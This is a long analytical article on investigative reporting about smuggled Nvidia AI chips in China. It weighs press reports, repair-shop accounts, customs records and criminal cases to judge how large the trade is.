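# Investigative journalism on the black market for banned Nvidia chips in China

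## The banned chips and the first reports of a Chinese market

The black market for Nvidia chips in China is a trade in AI processors that American companies may not export there without a licence. Brokers, shell companies and couriers smuggle the chips into the mainland, and dealers resell them. Most public knowledge of the trade comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal, The Information and the New York Times each published an investigation in the summer of 2024. Reuters, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have since published their own. The Financial Times reported the best-known figure, more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, in July 2025.

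Chip smuggling has two steps: diversion, when a chip leaves its declared buyer or destination on the way to China, and resale, when someone sells it inside China. Reporters who visit electronics markets in Shenzhen mostly see resale, while those who talk to brokers in Malaysia mostly hear about diversion. Very few accounts follow the same chip through both steps.

### The chips and the rules

The banned chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and are used to train and run AI models. The Nvidia data-centre chips that matter most here are the A100, H100, H200 and B200, in rising order of power. Developers of large models need hundreds or thousands of chips working together, so much of the trade is in ready-built servers that usually hold eight chips each. Confusing a count of servers with a count of chips therefore produces an error of a factor of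 eight, as happened with one of the 2024 reports.

Chinese buyers want these chips because the legal alternatives are worse or scarcer. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked at 22 notable AI models that had been developed exclusively in China by 2025 and whose hardware was public. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

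US export rules have changed repeatedly, so whether a chip can legally be sold to China depends on the date. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China. It tightened and widened the controls in October 2023, and this also made smuggling more worthwhile, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of it from 2024 on. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. The Trump administration reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Beijing responded by restricting H20 imports, so the US reversal did not simply restore the legal supply.

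In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100s smugglers had been selling the year before. The Wire China pointed out that on the same day the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based operation that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August under import licences granted case by case. The US licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach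 China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H100 and H200 generation in its third quarter and has now stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The licences covered far more than that. Records released by a House committee on November 19, 2026 show that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. It is unclear how many arrived, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

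A new BIS rule took effect on the same day. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres without breaking US rules. Rented chips stay abroad, so they should not be counted as smuggled, whatever their legal status now.

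The presence of a chip in China, as described in the 2024 reports, does not show how it got there. An H20 on sale in Shenzhen that summer was legal, and an A100 might have been imported before October 2022. An H100 is harder to explain as a legal import, because Nvidia launched it just as the first controls arrived.

### Why sellers talk, and what their talk can prove

Chip dealers in China advertise because the offence lies mostly in the export. The US also claims authority over later transfers abroad, but a dealer in Shenzhen is policed by Chinese authorities, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI makes the point in a parenthesis and cites no Chinese statute, so it is safer to say that the sale is generally not a crime. The remark also does not cover bringing goods into China without declaring them to customs.

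A dealer can post a price, answer a reporter's questions and take an order in one afternoon. People further up the supply chain face more legal risk because they work in places where the authorities may act on a US export case. The broker in The Information's story, who worked through Malaysia, "calls himself William".

This openness helps reporters but also skews what they find. Dealers who need customers are easy to locate, but journalists will mostly miss a company that ships chips to itself through a shell firm it set up abroad, because it has no reason to advertise. Dealers also have a motive to exaggerate, since claiming access to thousands of chips makes them look more serious than admitting to a dozen.

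It therefore matters a good deal whether a report shows that chips were on offer, that someone bought them, or that they arrived.

Offers are the easiest evidence to document but the weakest evidence of volume, because several brokers can advertise the same batch and a seller with no stock can take an order before looking for the chips. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings of separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS rightly called these data patchy and "likely unreliable". The photographs in some of the listings are better evidence than the stock figures, but a photograph of one machine cannot confirm that the seller has a large stock.

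To show that a sale took place, a reporter needs evidence of the buyer, such as a contract, a payment or a public tender that names the product. Even then, the chips may never be delivered, or may be old stock from before the controls.

Proving that chips were delivered requires evidence that ties them to a place, such as a shipping record or a witness who saw the servers running. C4ADS, a research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the black-market price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS thinks the true volume is much larger, since it counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly. Still, the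 gap between these shipments and the 100,000 H100s advertised shows how much estimates of the market's size depend on the kind of evidence one accepts.

### Three investigations in one summer

In an analysis at the end of 2023, CNAS judged that smuggling was fairly low but expected it to grow. The Wall Street Journal's July 2024 investigation was an early sign that it had grown.

The Journal found more than 70 distributors who openly advertised what they said were Nvidia's restricted chips, and it made direct contact with 25 of them. Buyers could usually get the goods within weeks, and some sellers offered whole servers with eight high-end chips for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Many of the sellers handled dozens of chips a month. The newspaper gave no total, but its reporting suggested that the quantities were too small for a technology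 giant, though large enough for a research institute or a startup.

It also found a courier, a Chinese student who was paid $600 to take six Nvidia chips past customs in Singapore. The chips were worth tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Semafor, he was pleased to have helped his country and earned some extra money. The shipment held little computing power. Epoch AI counts it as 1.9 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips' computing power relative to one H100, so the six were probably A100s.

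The student is the Journal's best evidence that chips physically moved, and the 70 distributors are its best evidence that the market was broad. Both provide little evidence of how many chips were traded. The Journal did not reach about 45 of the distributors, so they are evidence only of advertising.

The technology news site The Information reported on much bigger business in Qianer Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, published on August 12, 2024. The article opens with an electric appliance company in eastern China that placed a $120 million order for 300 servers containing 2,400 H100s, eight in each. According to the article, the company went to a chip broker in Malaysia rather than an authorised Nvidia distributor, and the broker had it set up a Malaysian shell company that concealed any link to the Chinese parent. A supplier who checked only the name on the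 order would have seen a Malaysian customer and had no obvious reason to refuse.

The broker was William, and his order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection. Nvidia sent staff to make sure that the expensive equipment was properly installed. If the inspection went as described, it is good evidence that the order was real, which makes the case much stronger than a dealer's unsupported claim. But inspecting servers installed for a Malaysian company could only show where they were that day, not where they would be a month later. The claim that they went on to China still rests on the broker's account of who his customer was.

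According to CNAS, most of the other sellers reporters interviewed also described working with several distributors, using shell companies overseas and relying on simple disguises, such as labelling a shipment as tea or toys.

The New York Times had published its own investigation on August 4, eight days before The Information. Its reporters, Ana Swanson and Claire Fu, found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor told them that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far more than the dozens a month in the Journal's account. Another described a deal worth $103 million.

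Adding the two newspapers' counts gives about 170 dealers in China, but this probably counts some businesses twice, because both newspapers looked at the same trade within weeks of each other. Neither newspaper counted how many shops held any stock. Researchers have since used these counts in statistical models of the whole trade, so the models' totals have the same weaknesses.

The Times reported more about the buyers than the other two did. It worked with C4ADS, which searched more than 100,000 publicly available procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. According to C4ADS, 12 state-affiliated bodies had bought such chips after the controls of October 2022. Some were already on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, because they had supported China's military modernisation. Others were large universities or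 research laboratories. The chips were used in research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters, among other things, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

Buyers drew up the procurement papers for their own purposes, so they had no reason to try to impress a reporter, as a shopkeeper might in an interview. But a purchase in 2023 does not show when the chip entered the country, and a university that bought an A100 from a local supplier may have received one that was imported legally. The papers also don't cover the whole market, since private companies do not publish their tenders.

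C4ADS also found one lead on the route. A Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan with paperwork that listed restricted Nvidia chips, and trade records showed the same company sending similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The records suggest a route through Vietnam, but they don't prove that the company sent on the same servers it imported.

The Times found no evidence that the banned chips on the market had come directly from Nvidia. Nvidia said that it follows the export rules but cannot control its entire distribution chain, and William's order shows how both could be true.

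### Chips or servers: checking the $103 million deal

Accounts of the largest deal the Times reported differ on whether it involved chips or servers. The Decoder describes a shipment of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024. Epoch AI also gives the figure as 2,000 chips. But O'Meara, writing for Asia Financial, says a Chinese entrepreneur shipped 2,000 servers. At eight chips per server, that would be 16,000 chips, more than six times William's order.

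The price is enough to decide between them.

| Deal | Price | Quantity | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server on offer, Wall Street Journal | about $300,000 | 1 server (8 chips) | $37,500 |
| William's order, The Information | $120 million | 300 servers (2,400 chips) | $50,000 |
| New York Times deal, if chips | $103 million | 2,000 chips | $51,500 |
| New York Times deal, if servers | $103 million | 2,000 servers (16,000 chips) | about $6,400 |

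If the vendor meant chips, his price is within 3 percent of the one The Information reported. The match is even closer because the shipment held "more than" 2,000, and 2,060 chips at $50,000 each come to exactly $103 million. If he meant servers, he sold each one for $51,500 when other dealers were asking $300,000 or $400,000.

At $6,400 a chip, the smuggler would also have taken a large loss. Epoch AI values several of its H100 cases at the manufacturer's price of about $25,000 a chip, roughly four times as much. Its list includes another large deal, by a broker identified as Mike, for 4,800 H100s at $230 million, or about $47,900 each. The smuggler's deal was therefore almost certainly for chips, not servers. The mistake is easy to make because chips like these normally travel inside servers, and O'Meara was summarising a Business Insider India story that itself summarised the Times.

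The Journal's lower figure of $37,500 does not contradict this. It is an asking price for an unspecified "high-end" server, which may be an older or weaker model, so the difference is not good evidence that prices rose over the summer.

High resale prices attracted people to the trade. Epoch AI estimates that the chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit on just three of the cases that the Times and The Information reported. BIS's entire annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

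The arithmetic cannot show that the $103 million shipment arrived, and the retellings also differ on the evidence for it. In The Decoder's version, the trader showed reporters evidence of the shipment, while in GZERO Media's, a vendor only said that he had arranged it, to a nearby warehouse. Evidence of a shipment would put the deal close to a documented delivery, depending on what he showed them. If there was only a vendor's word, the deal would remain a claimed sale at a believable price, which a dealer who knew the market could have made up.

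## The Financial Times's $1 billion and Reuters's repair shops

In 2024, reporters learned about the size of individual deals mostly from the people making them, but a year later the Financial Times had paperwork. On July 24, 2025, Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that sellers had shipped at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls. On the same day, Reuters reported on workshops in Shenzhen that repair banned Nvidia chips. The Financial Times wrote mostly about sales of new chips, and Reuters about older ones wearing out, so neither report confirms the other's numbers.

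### How the Financial Times reached its figure

The newspaper drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. In the contracts for the period, it found shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*. If fifty contracts covered the whole sum, they would average $20 million each, or more than 40 servers at the prices of the time. Wholesalers could well trade on that scale, but the contracts may have covered only part of the total, with the reporters' sources supplying the rest. The company filings probably helped little with the total, since such documents mainly record who owns a business.

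Contracts are evidence of sales rather than deliveries, although outlets that retold the story variously described the chips as "shipped", "smuggled" or "sold". There is also some evidence of delivery. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times had journalists in China and published pictures of server boxes with Supermicro and ASUS logos that sellers were advertising on social media. Both manufacturers denied knowing how their products had got there, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement. The pictures strongly suggest that some hardware arrived, but they don't show that a billion dollars' worth did.

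Adding up contracts can also count the same server twice. If one distributor sells a server to another, who sells it to a data-centre supplier, that server appears in two contracts.

Many outlets carried the $1 billion figure within days, which can make it look better supported than it is. Singh noted in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* that Reuters "could not independently verify" the report. Lee and Li cited Reuters, CNBC, The Register and Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, but all four were repeating the Financial Times's finding.

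The three months run roughly from mid-April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, to mid-July, when it relented. During that time, distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold B200s, H100s and H200s, according to Singh. They began selling B200s only in May, so buyers probably spent much of the money in little more than two months.

The $1 billion figure covers three months when buyers had just lost the H20, their main legal chip, so it does not imply a trade of $4 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the restriction. It is unclear whether demand recovered after China itself blocked the H20.

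### Gate of the Era

One seller, Gate of the Era, accounts for about two-fifths of the total. The Anhui company was founded in February 2025 amid speculation that Washington would restrict the H20, according to Swarajya, an Indian magazine, which also reported a link to a Shanghai company called China Century. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that Gate of the Era obtained at least two bulk consignments of B200 servers and then made an estimated $400 million in sales "through direct and secondary channels". The Financial Times could have counted some of the secondary sales twice if it also held contracts from dealers who bought from Gate of the Era.

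Lee and Li wrote that the company sold several hundred systems for nearly $400 million. At the prices they gave, $400 million buys between 820 and 950 servers, which is about the most that "several hundred" could mean. If the company sold 500, it took in about $230 million, and the Financial Times's total would drop to about $830 million unless the reporters had underestimated other sellers. The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on one estimate of sales by a five-month-old firm.

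### Turning dollars into chips

Accounts of the report disagree on price. Lee and Li put a unit of eight B200s at 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50 percent above the standard price. Swarajya gave 3.9 million to 3.95 million yuan (around $550,000). The lower range is the better one to use because traders separately told Reuters that an eight-chip B200 server cost "more than 3 million yuan". Prices also moved during the period, so the higher figure may be from a different week.

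Several accounts call these units "racks", which usually means tall cabinets holding several servers, but here a "rack" is a single server. Swarajya described one as the size of a large suitcase and weighing about 150 kilograms.

Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, or an average of nearly $42,000 each. It assumes that 55 percent were B200s because the Financial Times had called the B200 the "most sought-after — and widely available" chip, which is thin evidence for that share. Epoch AI then converts the 24,000 chips into 44,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with counting each B200 as about two and a half H100s.

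The number of chips changes a lot with the assumed price:

| Average price per chip | Chips | Eight-chip servers | H100-equivalents, if 55% are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 33,300 | 4,200 | 61,000 |
| $42,000 (Epoch AI) | 24,000 | 3,000 | 44,000 |
| $60,000 | 16,700 | 2,100 | 31,000 |

Epoch AI's average of $42,000 looks slightly low. Lee and Li reported that a B200 cost between $52,500 and $61,000. For Epoch AI's average to be right, the H100s and H200s must have sold for only $18,000 to $28,000. But the manufacturer's price of an H100 was about $25,000, and smugglers had been getting twice that a year earlier.

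Chinese tax invoices provide a rough check on Epoch AI's count. Bloomberg used them to show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, had obtained almost 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. That is about $38,000 a chip if each server held eight. This price is only a guide, because the invoices did not identify the chips and a company can charge its own subsidiary any price. Using $38,000 for everything except the B200s gives a total of 20,000 to 22,000 chips. Epoch AI's count would then be slightly high, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

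The computing power is less sensitive to price than the table suggests, because the last column holds the mix of chips constant, while in practice the average price varies with the mix. An average of $60,000 would mean that nearly all the chips were B200s, and 16,700 of those equal about 42,000 H100s. An average of $30,000 would suggest that most were H100s, which puts the total nearer 33,000 H100-equivalents than 61,000. The Financial Times's figure is therefore better converted into computing power than into a number of chips.

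The $1 billion is also based on the prices buyers in China paid. With a markup of 50 percent, the same goods were worth about $670 million at normal prices, which is the fairer number to compare with cases valued at the manufacturer's price.

Whatever the exact count, the servers moved as freight, not in suitcases through Singapore airport. Three thousand servers at 150 kilograms each weigh 450 tonnes.

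### The repair shops

Reuters instead examined the trade through repair shops. Its reporters spoke to two firms in Shenzhen that mostly repair H100s, but also A100s and a range of other chips. The story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, describes each firm's work in unusual detail.

The first firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and started repairing AI chips in late 2024. Business was so good that its owners set up a separate company, which now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its social media advertising shows a room that can hold 256 servers, where staff test repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The second firm used to rent out GPUs and switched to repairs in 2025. It said it could repair up to 200 chips a month, for about 10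 percent of a chip's original price. The work includes replacing fans and broken parts and finding faults in circuit boards and memory.

According to these two firms, around a dozen companies offer the service. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changed "around a dozen" to "at least a dozen", placed them all in Shenzhen, and described a test area with 256 servers in it. Reuters had reported only that the room could hold that many. The difference matters because 256 servers would contain about 2,000 chips.

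The two repair firms' claims are consistent with very different estimates of the number of chips in China. If twelve firms each repair 350 chips a month, the midpoint of the two claims, they do about 50,000 repairs a year. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so the stock would be about 100,000 to 250,000 chips. If instead the two firms are the biggest in the business and run at half their stated maximum, while the other ten each do 20 repairs a month, the same method gives 13,000 to 33,000 chips.

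Better information about the other ten companies would narrow the range but would not make the method reliable. The two-to-five-year figure is a rule of thumb that depends on how hard the owner runs the chip and how well he maintains it. It also doesn't apply evenly to a growing stock, since most H100s in China in mid-2025 were too new to have worn out. A badly repaired chip may come back and be counted again. Some of the chips were probably never smuggled, such as A100s bought before the 2022 ban, and "a range of other chips" could include the H20, which had been legal until April. The estimate could also be too low, because a large company may repair or scrap its own machines without sending them to a workshop in Shenzhen.

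The repair trade shows that banned chips were in China and in use, because a worn-out H100 has spent months or years running in a data centre. The H100s matter most, since they are unlikely to be legal imports from before the controls. Reuters still relied on the two firms' word that they mainly repair H100s. The firms had a commercial reason to sound busy, but less reason to lie about which model they repair.

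Both firms declined to be named. Repairing the chips is not illegal in China, according to Reuters, but they didn't want attention from either government.

### Gamers Nexus goes looking

A third piece of journalism that summer was a film about the trade by Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware. The outlet released it on August 17, 2025 and later published the script as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Its team booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China and shot more than 12 hours of interviews, many of them on the record. They met middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, users of the chips, and independent repairers.

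The repairers salvage valuable components from dead boards and modify GPUs by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's own versions. This complicates any count of the chips, because one processor may be sold first as an ordinary card and later, once rebuilt, as a different product.

The film also shows a part of the trade that the Financial Times's contracts probably didn't cover. One man in the United States bought video cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies. A viewer of the channel met another smuggler, who tested GPUs in a Prius that he drove around the western states. Both men operated on a much smaller scale than Gate of the Era, which handled bulk consignments.

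Each person Gamers Nexus interviewed led it to at least one more. This method works well for tracing how a chip gets from smuggler to user, but it is a poor way to measure a market because everyone in the sample knows someone else in it. The film puts the trade at "billions of dollars a year", which interviews of this kind cannot establish. The film is valuable mainly because it shows faces and workshops, whereas Reuters had to rely on anonymous sources. Gamers Nexus and Reuters independently found the same kinds of business.

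### Is a smuggled data centre a bad idea?

Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it provides service and support only for authorised products. To Reuters it called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter". (Lee and Li's version has Nvidia calling such data centres "technically and financially illegal", which is a different claim and surely a slip.)

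The economic half of the argument is weak. An H100 cost around $50,000 on the black market in 2024, so a repair at $1,400 to $2,800 costs about 3 to 6 percent as much as a replacement. Owners elsewhere can usually get a defective chip replaced for free under Nvidia's warranty, which lasts about three years. But a buyer who has already paid a 50 percent markup is unlikely to be deterred by a few percent more. Sellers of B200s had also started to offer their own testing and after-sales support, according to Lee and Li.

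Nvidia's technical argument is stronger. Replacing a fan or a faulty memory chip is much easier than keeping thousands of processors working together, and the two Shenzhen firms mostly handled H100s, so their success is weak evidence about the newer B200. Owners also lose revenue while a chip is being repaired, on top of the repair fee. Yet industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. Smuggled chips are evidently a worse product than supported ones, but "nonstarter" is an exaggeration.

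The company repeated a version of the argument in April 2026, telling Reuters that as systems grow larger and more complex, "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure".

### Prices since then

By that time Chinese buyers were paying far more. They now wanted the B300 server, which has eight chips of a newer model than the B200. It cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. At the end of April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters, citing four industry sources, that the price had nearly doubled to 7 million yuan, or $1 million. The US price was about $550,000, according to the same story, which The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*.

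In June the Financial Times talked to several Chinese chip traders and found that banned Nvidia AI servers were selling for about $1.1 million, more than double the price six months earlier, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Even the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had risen from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 since the start of the year, TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports.

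*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price of a B300 server at $2.8 million in early November, when Nvidia was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Later that month, a Washington Post reporter went to Shenzhen and found the servers openly on sale for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

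None of this shows that smuggling grew. Reuters's sources attributed the spring price increase to both strong demand and a crackdown that was drying up supply, and a shortage can raise prices even as fewer chips get through. Higher prices also mean that the same amount of money buys fewer chips. At $3 million a server, $1 billion buys about 2,700 chips, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's count for the same sum in 2025.

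Asking prices this high may not lead to many sales. Shenzhen resellers told the South China Morning Post that the B300 was out of stock at $3 million and that buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. The Post's reporter had found B300s on offer only about a week earlier. Both reports could be accurate, since resellers can offer servers they don't have in stock. The cost of renting a B300 in China had risen by almost 10 percent since mid-November, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. This difference in rental price trends is better evidence of a shortage in China than any single dealer's quote.

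*US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), citing a CNBC story, reported that thousands of B300s came up for sale in November. The chips were meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and their owners were selling because the new US rule had spoiled that business. They would count as smuggled only if someone then took them into the mainland. Not every chip on sale in Shenzhen stays in China. One vendor there told the Washington Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

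## Checking the reports against customs records and criminal cases

Dealers in Shenzhen have reasons to exaggerate, but importers filling in customs forms and defendants pleading guilty usually don't, so customs data and court cases are a useful check on newspaper reports. Prosecutors have a bias too, though, because they like to lead a press release with a large number, which is often the value of what someone ordered rather than what reached China.

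### What prosecutors have alleged and what defendants have admitted

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department made public in December 2025, shows that the value of the chips smugglers try to export can far exceed the value that reaches China. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China, the Texas news site Covering Katy reported. Hsu had paid his supplier $53 million, so most of the $160 million was probably orders he never paid for.

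At the manufacturer's price of about $25,000 each, $50 million buys 2,000 H100s. The vendor who described a $103 million deal to the New York Times in 2024 claimed to have shipped about that many at once, so his deal was large for this trade but not absurdly large.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with related conspiracies that the guilty pleas do not cover. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs in American warehouses with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts, so a search of trade records for Nvidia's name would have missed them.

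The Supermicro case is much bigger and mostly unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

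This pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They refer to "massive quantities" over the whole period but give no total, so headlines about $2.5 billion in smuggled servers go beyond what prosecutors alleged.

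The alleged cover-up also hints at the scale. The defendants are said to have set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to show inspectors after the real ones had gone. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If all of them were dummies standing in for B200 servers, the missing machines would have cost roughly $590 million to $690 million at normal prices. That is somewhat more than $510 million, but only about a quarter of the company's purchases.

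Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the scheme's scale. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

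On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The broker William was describing his Malaysian business to The Information during those same months. If prosecutors prove the case, it will be strong independent support for the claim that orders of that size were going through Malaysia.

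In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 B300 servers, of which they say 74 entered China.

| Case | Bought or ordered | Said to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper (Hsu) | $160 million | about $50 million | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | at least $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large |
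| EarthMade (Lui) | more than $300 million | more than $300 million | charged |
| Keelung | 130 servers | 74 servers | nine people indicted |

### The Supermicro servers and the Financial Times's $1 billion

Some of the servers in the Supermicro case may be among those the Financial Times counted. The shipments worth $510 million fall within the three months the newspaper covered. The servers held H200s and B200s, according to Fortune (2026), and the distributors in the newspaper's report were selling both. Its pictures of goods for sale included boxes with Supermicro's logo.

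Prosecutors presumably valued the servers at the price the pass-through company paid. The Financial Times based its total on Chinese prices, which were about 50 percent higher. At those prices, the servers would have sold for about $765 million, so the alleged scheme could account for as much as three-quarters of the newspaper's total.

The prosecutors' account is good evidence for the reporters' $1 billion estimate because the reporters worked from sales contracts in China and the prosecutors from the American end of the supply chain. If a single supply route moved as much in about three weeks as prosecutors allege, a total of $1 billion in three months is easy to believe.

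The two figures shouldn't be added together, however, because they may include some of the same servers. If none of the servers overlapped, the total would be nearly $1.8 billion at Chinese prices, and if all of them did, it would stay at $1 billion. The total is probably in between, since brokers in the Supermicro case had their own customers in China, and some of those customers may have taken delivery without involving any dealer whose contracts the reporters saw. Serial numbers would show whether the same servers were counted twice, as would the pass-through company's name on one of those contracts.

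Those three weeks may also have been unusual. The Biden administration had planned to require permits for chips going to Southeast Asia, starting on May 15, 2025, but Trump scrapped the plan. Megaspeed, a company in the region, made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before that date, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The people behind the Supermicro shipments may also have been rushing to ship before the permit system began.

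### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Alibaba is one of its main customers. Megaspeed began as part of a Chinese gaming company and held just $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, used a trade database to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. The chips went to data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, and serving them this way was not necessarily illegal.

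Bloomberg followed in December with a larger count, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. It found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. That is roughly $34,000 per GPU, a normal price, so probably nobody mistook chips for servers in the data.

Nvidia had told US officials how many chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed. Its count was 50,000 lower than Bloomberg's, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Bloomberg was comparing it with the same 136,000, Nvidia had counted about 86,000. At $34,000 each, the 50,000 missing chips would be worth $1.7 billion, more than the Financial Times's total estimate.

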